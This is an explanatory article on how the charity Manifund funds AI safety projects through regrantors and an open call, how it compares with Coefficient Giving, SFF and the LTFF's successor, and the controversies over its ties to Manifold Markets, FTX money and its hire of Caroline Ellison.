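# Manifund's place among AI safety funders

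## What Manifund is and which funders surround it

Manifund is a small American charity that passes donors' money to projects, chiefly in AI safety, which aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Austin Chen, who came from the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, co-founded it in 2023. Its legal name is still Manifold for Charity. Most of its work happens on a public website where people request money, donors respond, and the amounts and reasons stay visible. By its own count, Manifund had paid $18 million to 520 projects by late November 2026.

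Several much larger funders work in the same field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the charity updates regularly, covers thirteen funders, including Manifund. Three of the others matter most for understanding Manifund's place among them. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent organisation, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF).

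### How a grant reaches a project

An applicant posts a public proposal that describes the project and gives the amount requested, the minimum needed to begin, and a deadline. The applicant also signs a grant agreement. If donors' offers reach the minimum before the deadline, Manifund pays out. Manifund accepts proposals for any public benefit that US charity law allows, so its site lists requests for animal welfare and biosecurity as well as AI.

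An offer can come from an ordinary donor or from a regrantor. In regranting, a donor gives grant budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone what to fund. They usually do this part-time, alongside a job in the field. Regrantors may pick from the proposals on the site or look for projects themselves. For example, Neel Nanda, a regrantor and researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 in February 2026 to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. He wrote on its page, "I asked Forethought to apply". Four other regrantors added between $5,000 and $100,000 each that month, which brought the total to $365,000 without a committee decision.

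Manifund checks each grant before paying. It allows payments to registered charities and individuals, and to companies after due diligence, but never to political campaigns. It can veto a grant for any reason, though it promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, but Manifund scrutinizes those grants more closely. The donor who supplied the budget has no veto. Manifund argues in *Ways to give* that the coordination this would require would burden everyone without making the grants much better.

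Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's written reasons on its website, though some reasons run to several paragraphs and some small grants have none. This rules out confidential grants, and in guidance written before the recent closures and renamings, Manifund refers those to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy. Manifund says that in urgent cases the money can reach the grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant.

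Manifund takes 5% of donations towards its running costs, and it asks large donors to the regranting programme to add 5% for the same purpose. It prefers taking a cut to raising money for its operations separately, because donors' willingness to pay it tests whether the service is worth its cost.

### Regranting, the open call and payments for others

Manifund does three different jobs, and discussions of its size or usefulness easily run them together.

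Manifund promotes regranting more than its other work. It names SFF's Speculation Grants and the Future Fund's regrants among the earlier programmes the model comes from. The Future Fund was a foundation that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. For 2025, Manifund planned to give each regrantor at least $100,000 to distribute, typically in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It looks for people who can spend at least five hours a month on regranting and who already meet promising researchers in their daily work. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers because they can often get a good project funded without a regranting budget, so giving them one would be less counterfactual. The counterfactual is what would have happened without a grant, especially whether another funder would have paid.

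In July 2026, Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, showed 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The dashboard gives no dates for these figures, but they must go back to the regranting programme's start in 2023, because Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes the dashboard as the record of every regrant the charity has made. The same piece puts the regranting budget to date at $5.2 million. A later count on Manifund's website, from November 2026, was $5.64 million.

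The dashboard lists every grant for the most recent cycle, which Manifund labels "2025" although it runs from April 2025 to June 2026. The cycle covers 146 grants worth $2.0 million, out of a budget of $2.1 million. Manifund says it has 13 regrantors for 2025, but 14 appear in the list, including two who gave only $100 each. Three of the first ten people announced for that year do not appear in it. About half the grants were for $5,000 or less, many of them for travel to a conference or a few weeks of research. But eight projects received $1.1 million of the $2.0 million, and two regrantors, Nanda and Joel Becker of the AI evaluation group METR, gave roughly two-fifths of the total.

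The open call is Manifund's public listing, where anyone may post a proposal and any donor or regrantor may fund it. Manifund compares it to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Regrantors account for just under a third of the $18 million that has passed through Manifund. Some of the rest came from donors who chose projects themselves. Manifund also runs or hosts separate funding rounds. One of these, grantmaking.ai, distributed $1 million in summer 2026 to 33 projects chosen from 581 applications.

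A few of Manifund's rounds have used impact certificates, which are shares in a prize that a project may later win. Investors buy the certificates, and their money pays for the work now. The prize comes from a retroactive funder, a donor who pays for results after the work is done. Investors collect their share of the prize if the project succeeds and bear the loss if it fails.

Manifund also handles payments for donors who have already decided where to give. Many American donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which generally pay out only to registered charities. An independent researcher has no charitable status and so cannot receive such a gift directly. Under an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives the money and passes it on to the project. Manifund provides this service and handles the agreements and bank transfers, according to its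 *Why self fund your regranting*. The blogger Scott Alexander found paying people so tedious after the first round of his ACX Grants in 2021 that he had Manifund handle the payouts for later rounds. Other funders also send grants, loans and investments through Manifund. Since 2026 it has also sought "self-funded regrantors", people with at least $50,000 of their own to give who want to choose the grants themselves but have Manifund do the paperwork.

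### Coefficient Giving, SFF and the LTFF's successor

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Salaried staff choose the grants, usually after seeking out the recipients themselves, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes they work on. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. Outsiders can apply in two main ways. The first is a standing call for work that builds the field's capacity, such as training programmes, events and media. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites both individuals and organisations to apply, and UC Santa Cruz's notice about the call, *Open call*, lists the average grant as around $300,000. The second, Project Tailwind, began in September 2026 and seeks founders of new organisations, with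 funding from $200,000 upwards. Neither is well suited to someone who wants a few thousand dollars for a side project, although the capacity-building call does allow small grants.

SFF's money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, until Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in the main round of 2026. Part-time evaluators called Recommenders (twelve in both 2025 and 2026) judge applications using a method called the S-Process. Each Recommender estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at each grant size, and the funder similarly estimates how much good it would do to give each Recommender another dollar to allocate. Software combines these estimates into a single allocation, which the funder may then adjust.

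This method doesn't require a majority, so a few enthusiasts can secure a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, for example, lists a $1.61 million recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. Of that, $1.56 million came from the three Recommenders on one specialised track. Recommendations in the round ranged from about $16,000 to $2 million and averaged about $390,000.

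The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accepts applications all year through a single form. A full round takes six to eight months, and SFF will not recommend money to individuals unless they have already found a fiscal sponsor. The form also serves as an application for a Speculation Grant, a fast grant made outside the main round. Any one of about 40 "Speculators", who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to allot, can approve such a grant, in principle within a week. A Speculator's approval is also the only way to guarantee a place in the main round.

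The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) Speculation Grants are the closest thing to Manifund's regranting among the older funders, but the accounting is stricter. If an organisation has received a Speculation Grant of Y dollars and the next main round recommends Z, SFF pays only the excess, max(0, Z − Y). The round's evaluators also score the earlier grant, and SFF uses the score to reset the Speculator's budget. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives the example of a Speculator with $200,000 who grants $50,000 to an institute. The evaluators later judge that grant to be worth $33,000, measured against the most valuable dollar in the round, and Tallinn has set aside enough to credit all such grants at three times their assessed value. The Speculator therefore gets $99,000 of budget back and holds $249,000. Manifund also raises the budgets of regrantors whose grants look good,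 but by judgement, with no published formula.

The LTFF was a pooled fund, in which a team of grantmakers decides how to spend many donors' combined money. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants a year, but made only 20 grants in 2025. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over some kinds of grants. TAIF keeps the pooled model. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes grants of typically $10,000 to $150,000 for individuals, new organisations and new projects, with applications always open. EA Funds describes a full-time team, but Manifund counts one full-time member, Lowe Lundin, and two part-time advisers. TAIF began with about $0.9 million from the LTFF and is still raising money. It had published no grants by 1 November 2026.

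### How the sums compare

The figures below come from the bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition. Manifund compiled them, so it is describing its own competitors, and it calls many of the numbers best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| SFF | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
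| Manifund | $6M | 144 (distinct projects) | $8M | 2 |
| TAIF (LTFF in 2025) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

On these numbers, Manifund moved about 1.5% as much money as Coefficient Giving in 2025, and will move about 0.8% as much in 2026 if both forecasts hold. Manifund is growing, but more slowly than Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for the research organisation Resolution, announced in July 2026, is nearly nine times everything Manifund has paid out since it began. Manifund gave about five times as much as the LTFF in 2025, when the LTFF, the older fund, was already in decline.

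These ratios are approximate. The full bulletin counts some money twice, because one funder's grant can pass through another before reaching a project. The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving covers catastrophic risks in general, so its AI safety share is smaller. Manifund's total seems to include all donations made on its site, including some to projects unrelated to AI. Correcting for these errors could noticeably change the 2026 percentage, but the two organisations would still differ greatly in size.

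The grant counts are even less reliable. Manifund's 144 is a count of distinct projects, while the other rows are counts of grants. An earlier version of the bulletin gave 234 for the same year, probably because it included separate contributions to the same project. Even by the lower count, Manifund funded more than half as many projects as Coefficient Giving made grants. Its average was about $41,000 per project, compared with $1.8 million per grant at Coefficient Giving.

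Manifund is no longer the only organisation giving small sums quickly. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, began making grants at scale in 2026 with Coefficient Giving among its backers. By 1 November it had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, almost all of it that year, while Manifund's donors had given $7.05 million. BlueDot's Rapid Grants go up to $20,000. The form takes about fifteen minutes, and applicants get a decision in five days on average.

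## Manifund's ties to Manifold Markets, Manifest and its early funders

Manifund started as a side project of Manifold Markets, which Austin Chen co-founded in December 2021. Manifold runs prediction markets, where users bet a play currency called mana on future events and the odds serve as forecasts. In 2022 the company created a charity, Manifold for Charity, so that traders could turn their mana into real donations, and the FTX Future Fund gave it $500,000 to pay for the donations. Manifund said in its review of 2023 that another reason for the scheme was that outsiders find "gambling for charity" easier to understand than gambling for fake money.

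### From charity markets to a grants site

The charity's second purpose came from Scott Alexander, who wanted to run the next round of ACX Grants on impact certificates. In early 2023 he asked Manifold to try the idea on a small scale first. They chose forecasting projects because Alexander felt qualified to judge those. Manifold's own staff were busy, so Chen hired Rachel Weinberg, then his girlfriend, for six weeks, and the two of them built the site in under two weeks. The trial awarded about $30,000 in prizes to 20 projects.

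Chen and Weinberg then had little to do until the projects finished. While they waited, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, suggested copying that fund's regranting programme and introduced them to a donor Manifund calls "D". D provided $1.5 million and chose five regrantors, including Aschenbrenner. The programme opened in July 2023. By then Weinberg was working full-time at Manifund, which listed her and Chen as its founders when it applied to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator that year.

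Chen kept working part-time for Manifold until 2 April 2024, when he resigned and returned his unvested shares. He felt work on the product had shrunk to small adjustments, and the company's goals of more daily users and a larger investment round did not inspire him. He particularly disliked work that got people addicted to the site. He had once hoped that prediction markets would guide important decisions, but he now thought a yes-or-no market carried too little information for that. Even Manifold's staff did not use its markets to run the company. He had also planned to build a huge company and give away the proceeds later, but because of AI he no longer thought there was time. He said he would focus on Manifund in the longer term.

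### Who paid for it

By mid-2023 three donors had given the charity about $2.4 million, and the Future Fund had separately put $1 million into the company.

| Funder | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | $500,000 | Manifold for Charity | Charity prediction markets |
| FTX Future Fund | $1 million | Manifold Markets | Investment in return for shares |
| Donor D | $1.5 million | Manifold for Charity | Regranting |
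| SFF | About $400,000 | Manifold for Charity | Unrestricted |

ACX Grants and EA Funds, which are part of the same circle, also funded Manifold. Manifund credits ACX Grants with getting the company started.

Manifund thought that D's five regrantors were too few, so it chose eleven more and gave them budgets of about $50,000 each, mainly from SFF's general support. SFF was therefore a backer of Manifund as well as a fellow funder, and its money reached projects through people it had not selected. Some of these regrantors had little or no record of making grants. Manifund called this "hits-based delegating", meaning that it expected some of its choices to disappoint and hoped that a few would do very well.

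Manifund kept the FTX grant separate from its regranting money. When it launched regranting, the charity markets had used only about $120,000 of the $500,000 grant. Chen said that money from D and SFF would pay for the regrants. He called the ethical questions about the remaining FTX money "somewhat thorny", but he did not rule out spending it on something else.

Chen also sought larger sponsors, and less than twelve hours after the launch he applied for $500,000 from Lightspeed Grants, a programme that used allocation software from Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley non-profit. About 60% would have gone to new regrantors, 30% to topping up the budgets of good ones and 10% to running costs. In the application he described funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial". He hoped to move about $10 million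 by the end of the year.

The request to Open Philanthropy was ten times larger. In its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, Manifund asked for $5 million in unrestricted money, which would have tripled what it had raised. It offered to help Open Philanthropy hand decisions to more people and wanted to hire a full-time grantmaker. Its most ambitious idea was a yearly AI safety prize of more than $1 million, paid through impact certificates.

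Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed and Y Combinator turned Manifund down. Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects in 2023, about a fifth of what Chen had hoped for.

Since then Manifund has relied on its cut of donations and on donors who use its site. One of the largest is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager, founded in 2023 and which pools money from several donors. According to Manifund, the fund gave $1.75 million through the site in 2025 and $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026. That was more than a quarter of the money Manifund moved in 2025 and almost two-fifths in 2026. Another donor, Anton Makiievskyi, gave the $1 million for grantmaking.ai.

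### The claim from FTX's creditors

The Future Fund's money later led to a lawsuit. OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024) lists a complaint of 8 November 2024, in which FTX's bankrupt companies sought $508,000 from Manifold Markets as "fraudulent transfers". In bankruptcy law this term also covers payments that an insolvent company made without getting fair value in return, so the recipient need not have done anything dishonest.

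In July 2025 the FTX companies added Manifold for Charity to the case and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000, close to the charity grant and the company investment combined. Piancey (2026) reported in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* that the case was still unresolved in September 2026. A loss could be serious for Manifund because the sum is about a quarter of what it gave out in 2025, and most of the money on its site belongs to projects rather than to its own budget.

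A second dispute concerned a bonus owed to Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who had helped with FTX's charitable giving and wanted to send $650,000 of it to Manifold for Charity. The trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). A court sided with Rheingans-Yoo in January 2026, and the trust appealed. By then the named recipient was 1Day Sooner, another non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

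### What Manifund took from Manifold

Chen was involved in both organisations, which also shared a legal name. He believed that openness had helped Manifold grow, and he modelled Manifund's public applications on that openness. Both organisations built software quickly and tested it by using it themselves.

In the winter of 2023–24, Manifund also worked directly for Manifold's benefit by running the Manifold Community Fund, which offered about $10,000 in prizes in each of three monthly rounds for projects that served Manifold's users. Chen's team picked the subject because they knew it well enough to judge the results. Manifund also kept running the charity markets, with a cap of $10,000 a month, but had no plans to improve them.

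Manifund could not recreate Manifold's community. People came to Manifold to argue and bet with each other for fun, but hardly anyone did that on Manifund's grants site. By the end of 2023, discussion among its regrantors had faded too.

The businesses have since diverged. In a 2025 letter to investors, Manifold said it had shut down its sweepstakes, which had given it a legal way to run election and sports markets, and returned to play money. Some of its former executives now run MNX, a crypto exchange. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) describes MNX as selling bets on the value of AI companies.

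Manifold itself now receives philanthropic money. On 1 November 2026 it said that funders on Lightcone Commons had decided "to collectively grant $275,000 to Manifold Markets". Lightcone Commons is a new platform where donors fund grants jointly, and many AI safety groups receive money from the same pool. Its first round, of about $45 million, included money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the LTFF, among others. Chen, who had left Manifold two and a half years earlier, had once planned to get rich from the company and give the money away.

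### Manifest

Manifest is a yearly festival for people interested in forecasting and prediction markets. Manifold hosted the first in Berkeley in September 2023 at Lighthaven, a campus that belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure. Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10* says the event "only happened because Lighthaven existed". Manifold took a chance on Saul Munn as an organiser after two video calls.

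Manifold hosted the festival again in June 2024, aiming for 500 to 700 people. Chen had left the company two months earlier but kept working on the festival. The Manifest (2025) website named Manifold and Manifund as joint hosts, and Chen now counts the festival among Manifund's activities, so it has at least partly moved with him from the company to the charity.

Critics of the 2024 festival objected that some speakers had links to race science, which claims that races differ by nature in traits such as intelligence. Longterm Wiki's *Manifest (Forecasting Conference)* (2026), a machine-written reference page, describes the dispute as one between intellectual openness and community standards. The festival returned to the same venue in 2025 and 2026, and the 2025 guests included Alexander and the statistician Nate Silver.

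The latest Manifest, held on 12–14 June 2026, was announced as a festival "ostensibly about prediction markets" but really about meeting people (Manifest, 2026). Feelings about the markets themselves were mixed. In *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It* (2026), Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, worried that sports contracts were fuelling addiction. Chen had raised a similar concern about Manifold when he left.

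The organisers tell potential sponsors that people find jobs and collaborators at Manifest, a promotional claim about careers rather than grants. The 2026 edition opened with a free career fair. The best-documented result for Manifund is the hire of Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm Alameda Research, who approached Chen at his booth at the 2026 festival to ask about joining his team.

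### Objections to the close ties

The first public objection came in July 2023, when Manifund announced its regrantors. An anonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the founder's girlfriend, Weinberg, had $50,000 to give away. She was young, had not finished university and had no record as a grantmaker, and the commenter wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word.

Chen answered that he and Weinberg had married the month before, and that he had consulted Alexander and the charity's board before hiring her. He said the budget was there because they both needed to make real grants to build a good site for grantmakers. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had at first told Chen she didn't want the money. But using the site had led her to change its questions for regrantors, how it displayed projects that needed more money, and many smaller things. She added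 that without her the $50,000 would have sat in a bank account.

Other commenters accepted that testing your own product is useful but doubted that it took $50,000. One suggested making smaller grants from a total of $10,000. Chen replied that $10,000 pays a researcher for only a month or two, so it would be enough for just one grant. Another commenter pointed out that Manifold's whole business assumed that people take play money seriously. If that was true, Weinberg could have tested the site with pretend grants.

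The couple's reply makes a good case for giving Weinberg some budget, but a weaker one for giving her as much as regrantors whom Manifund chose for their judgement. The board was also a weak check. Its members were Chen and two people who had joined when the charity only ran Manifold's donation markets, and by the end of the year Chen himself wanted to add members with more relevant experience.

Manifund also did business with people it knew well. In 2023 it made two loans of $300,000, each about an eighth of all it had raised by mid-year. One went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which was short of cash. The other went to AltX, the trading firm of Marcus Abramovitch, who was a Manifund regrantor. Manifund disclosed both loans and earned a return on them. Abramovitch now leads Manifund's Falcon Fund, a $500,000 programme that began in April 2026.

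Ellison's hiring revived these concerns on a larger scale. She had served a prison sentence for her part in the FTX fraud, and she worked at Manifund for two months under the name "Carol" before the charity revealed who she was. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, Chen and Carol (2026) apologised for the pseudonym but defended the decision. Chen wrote of "a keen debt to the FTX Future Fund", which had paid for Manifold's start and for the conference where he met his wife. He also praised Ellison's work, which included building a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth between tens and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

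One reader replied that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the centre would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. The centre also recruits staff for EA Funds, which runs TAIF, so the rebuke came from an organisation with ties to another funder in the field. Toon (2026) quotes Chen's fear that "this might be lights out for Manifund" in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*.

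Seven weeks after the announcement, Manifund was still open and expected to give more in 2026 than in 2025. Most of the year's money had probably arrived before anyone outside Manifund knew it had hired Ellison, so donations in 2027 will be a better test of whether the hire has made donors lose trust in Manifund.

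## Which funding gap Manifund fills: three views

Whether donors should keep giving through Manifund depends both on their trust in its staff and on what it does that other funders can't or won't do. People in the field disagree about the second point. Manifund argues that one informed person can find and pay for good projects faster than a committee can. People who have worked for pooled funds reply that grants benefit when several people check them and that some applicants need privacy. A third view is that other funders now make small, fast grants too, so the gap has largely closed.

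### The case for letting one person decide

Manifund started regranting partly because grants had become slow. After FTX collapsed, the Future Fund's money disappeared and applicants waited much longer for answers, as Manifund's founders found when they applied for grants themselves. Approved applicants could also wait a long time to be paid. A grantee replying to *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker's account of his first months in the role, said that other funders had once paid out nine months later than promised.

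A regrantor can decide after a single conversation. In 2023 Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on biosecurity, gave $41,700 to a team that wanted to get a proposal to the British government by October. Her budget of about $50,000 covered the whole cost, so nobody else had to agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for computing power a couple of days after the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez told him that a shortage was holding up several projects. Two months later he looked at the projects' progress and gave another $200,000.

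Regrantors may also know about work that no funder has heard of. Becker says three of his eight grantees asked for money only because of him. One of them, Robert Long, was an expert on AI consciousness who wasn't sure whether to ask. A fund that waits for applications would not have considered him.

Manifund's third argument is that it publishes more detail per grant than any other AI safety funder, which lets donors judge each regrantor by their past choices. Publicity may also improve those choices. Becker found he thought harder about regrants than about his own donations, mainly because he felt responsible for the results and didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers.

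In 2026 Manifund added the argument that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A professional with millions to give will fund the best proposals first, so the last $100,000 goes to the weakest project that still seems worth funding. A part-time grantmaker with less skill but different contacts may know of two or three better projects, so a donor can gain by moving that last $100,000 to them. Manifund also argues that a foundation can grow only by hiring, training and managing more staff, while a regranting programme can hand out more budgets and enlarge the ones that go well.

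This argument works only if the professional would not have funded the newcomer's best projects anyway. Otherwise the donor has saved Coefficient Giving some money, which Manifund says neither it nor its donors want to do. The argument also supports small budgets much better than large ones. Becker expected the value of each regrantor's grants to fall faster than a central fund's, because one person hears about fewer projects. He warned that this makes early grants look unusually strong. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 includes 20 starting budgets of $50,000, which fits his point. But it also includes 15 budgets of $200,000 for people with good records, where a comparison based on someone's first $100,000 no longer applies.

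### The case for a fund

In late 2024, an LTFF manager made two objections to Manifund while asking donors to keep the LTFF going. The manager said that no funder on Manifund has to evaluate a proposal, so applicants can't count on a proper assessment, and that applicants can't confidentially share private needs or private facts that would help their case. The LTFF, by contrast, promised to read any proposal that could plausibly do a lot of good for the long-term future. It kept its application form open all year, although the manager admitted that response times varied.

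Ozzie Gooen, who had been a grantmaker at the LTFF, raised a different concern when Manifund announced its regrantors in July 2023. He thought he made better grants as part of a team. At the LTFF, managers scored each proposal and funded those whose average score was high enough. Gooen wanted some regrantors to lead teams, and he suggested that one full-time investigator gather information for all the regrantors. He also suggested that staff check on grantees afterwards and keep a list of experts to consult, so that each regrantor didn't have to do this alone.

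Austin Chen agreed that voting made sense for grants above some threshold, perhaps $100,000, but preferred to move faster on grants under about $20,000.

When EA Funds launched TAIF in August 2026, it argued that a fund hears about more small projects than a donor giving alone, learns from thousands of applications, and spreads the cost of checking and paying grantees over many grants. A fund can also take applications from strangers, and EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to look for. These are good reasons for most people not to pick projects themselves, but weaker ones against regranting, because Manifund already shares the paperwork and tries to choose regrantors with unusual knowledge. EA Funds concedes that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would recommend.

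### What happened in 2023

The LTFF manager's first objection fits Manifund's 2023 open call quite well. People posted 150 projects, and about 40 individual donors gave $95,000, or roughly $630 per project. One donor gave more than a quarter of the total. Some projects also got money from regrantors, and Chen spent half his regranting budget on them. But Manifund found that regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. It also thought that many proposals were weak or a bad fit, so the low total doesn't show how many good ones went unfunded.

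Manifund has since started reviewing some applications. In the grantmaking.ai round of summer 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications and screened out 143. The Falcon Fund aims to decide within about a week. Applicants to these programmes are more likely to have their proposals read properly than those who post a project and wait for donors.

Regranting had a different problem in 2023. Several of the best-known regrantors hardly used their budgets for most of the year. The five regrantors donor D chose could each give up to about $400,000, but they were busy, and Manifund concluded that even this much money didn't justify spending much of their time looking for projects. Gooen had warned in July that regrantors might not spend their money, and Chen had replied that this was already one of his main worries.

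Two weeks before the end of 2023, much of the money was still unspent. Then Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave recommended grants that together exceeded the remaining budget. Manifund turned down two that it would normally have approved, and apologised for possibly raising those applicants' hopes. Regrantors therefore couldn't always make offers knowing that they had the money to back them, although Manifund later advertised this as a benefit of regranting. Manifund also doubted that so many of the best opportunities had happened to appear at the end of the year. The regrantors could probably have funded the same projects, or slightly better ones, months earlier.

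Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, was the exception among the five. He made nine grants to technical AI safety projects, and Manifund raised his budget so that he would keep looking for projects to fund. Someone with a busy job can still be an active grantmaker, but fame is a poor predictor of who will be.

The eleven regrantors with smaller budgets had about $400,000 between them, started 11 grants and contributed to 41. The five with larger budgets had $1.4 million, started five and contributed to 15. These counts support having many small budgets, but they measure only activity. At a review in September, D thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. Manifund agreed, but admitted it was poorly placed to judge because it had chosen people who knew more about their fields than it did.

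Small budgets also had drawbacks. Becker had expected to find projects through his large professional network, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations. He suspected that $50,000 was too little for the most ambitious suggestions, such as paying a talented person to start an organisation.

### Other sources of small grants

Several other programmes now make the kind of grant that Manifund promotes. The times below come from the funders, and some are averages while others are targets.

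| Programme | Usual size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–200,000 | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Falcon Fund (part of Manifund) | $25,000–150,000 | About a week |
| TAIF | $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, longer at present |

BlueDot is Manifund's clearest competitor for very small grants. According to Manifund, BlueDot had made 1,181 Rapid Grants worth $3.5 million by 1 November 2026, or about $3,000 each. About half of Manifund's recent regrants were for $5,000 or less, so many of those recipients could probably have applied to BlueDot and heard back just as quickly.

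SFF's Speculation Grants compete with Manifund to fund larger projects. The Speculators have about $20 million between them, up from $4 million when the programme began. That is roughly ten times Manifund's latest regranting budget. SFF says more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant.

These grants are harder to get than they look from the figures. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, Chen called SFF's application the most complicated he had ever seen. Although Chen runs a funding platform, he hadn't realised that someone with a good project might quickly get $50,000 this way. Habryka said that in 2026 SFF stopped Speculators from funding any advocacy groups, and about 25 organisations that had expected money had to wait. He guessed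 that the delayed grants totalled $3 million to $10 million. The Speculators' independence was therefore limited, as is that of Manifund's regrantors, whose grants Manifund can veto.

Habryka said this episode pushed him to build Lightcone Commons. *Lightcone Commons* describes rounds in which evaluators share information and software divides each project's cost between the funders who want to support it. "Direct grantors" can also pay immediately without asking anyone. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. This design combines the speed of regranting with the shared review that Gooen wanted.

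The third view looks strong in late 2026 because there are so many alternatives, but it would have looked much weaker a year earlier. The LTFF had gone from making at least 100 grants a year to making 20 in 2025. EA Funds' grants database is incomplete, but its separate payout chart shows the same number for 2025, so the fall is real. BlueDot made 17 Rapid Grants that year, worth less than $10,000 in total. Manifund was one of the few funders still making many small grants.

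BlueDot has since given away more in 2026 than the LTFF did in a typical year. Part of this funding replaces a career-transition programme that Coefficient Giving closed in September, sending its applicants to BlueDot. TAIF is meant to take over the LTFF's broader role, including grants to independent researchers, but it has not yet published any grants.

A second or third source of small grants that looks redundant can also be badly needed a year later, because funders in this field come and go. The LTFF manager who defended the fund in 2024 recalled serious talk in early 2022 of closing it, when other organisations were supposed to take over its work. Many of those replacements never appeared. Since then the LTFF has closed, Longview Philanthropy has begun closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund seems to be winding down.

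### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF closed because its managers had come to think that their other work, such as research or running organisations, did more good than making grants. They had always done both. The fund wasn't short of money. It had about $3.7 million left, roughly three times what it gave away in 2025.

Legal difficulties also wore the managers down. The LTFF belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants its managers liked best were legally awkward or risky for the centre's reputation, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. Such grants took up a lot of time, and the fund's outgoing head had begun to avoid considering grants that the centre would find hard to handle. The managers also saw that other funders had started making many small grants. They chose not to pass the LTFF's name to the new team because they thought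 the fund's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people.

The LTFF also relied on part-timers, and SFF's Recommenders are part-time, so it is misleading to describe the dispute as one between Manifund's part-timers and a pooled fund's professionals. The LTFF used part-timers for the same reason Manifund does, which is that people doing the work should know which other work deserves money. Habryka goes further and argues that full-time grantmakers judge worse because they lose touch with the work. TAIF is moving the other way with a full-time head, partly because the Animal Welfare Fund, also part of EA Funds, did well after hiring one.

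Manifund has also become less wary of professional grantmakers. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, its wish list for 2026, Manifund invites staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, another large funder, reasoning that they sometimes find projects too small or too odd for their employers. The list also includes a former LTFF manager. Regranting still differs from a pooled fund in that one person can approve a grant without colleagues' agreement and has to defend it in public.

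### Speed, publicity and what is scarce

For very small grants, speed probably costs little. A mistake with $3,000 wastes less than several experts' time would, and an applicant who waits too long may take a safer job instead. Large grants are different, and Manifund's own review of its record supports Gooen here. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, picked out three that seemed a poor fit for regranting:

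- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a new test of AI systems.
- Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs.
- Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast.

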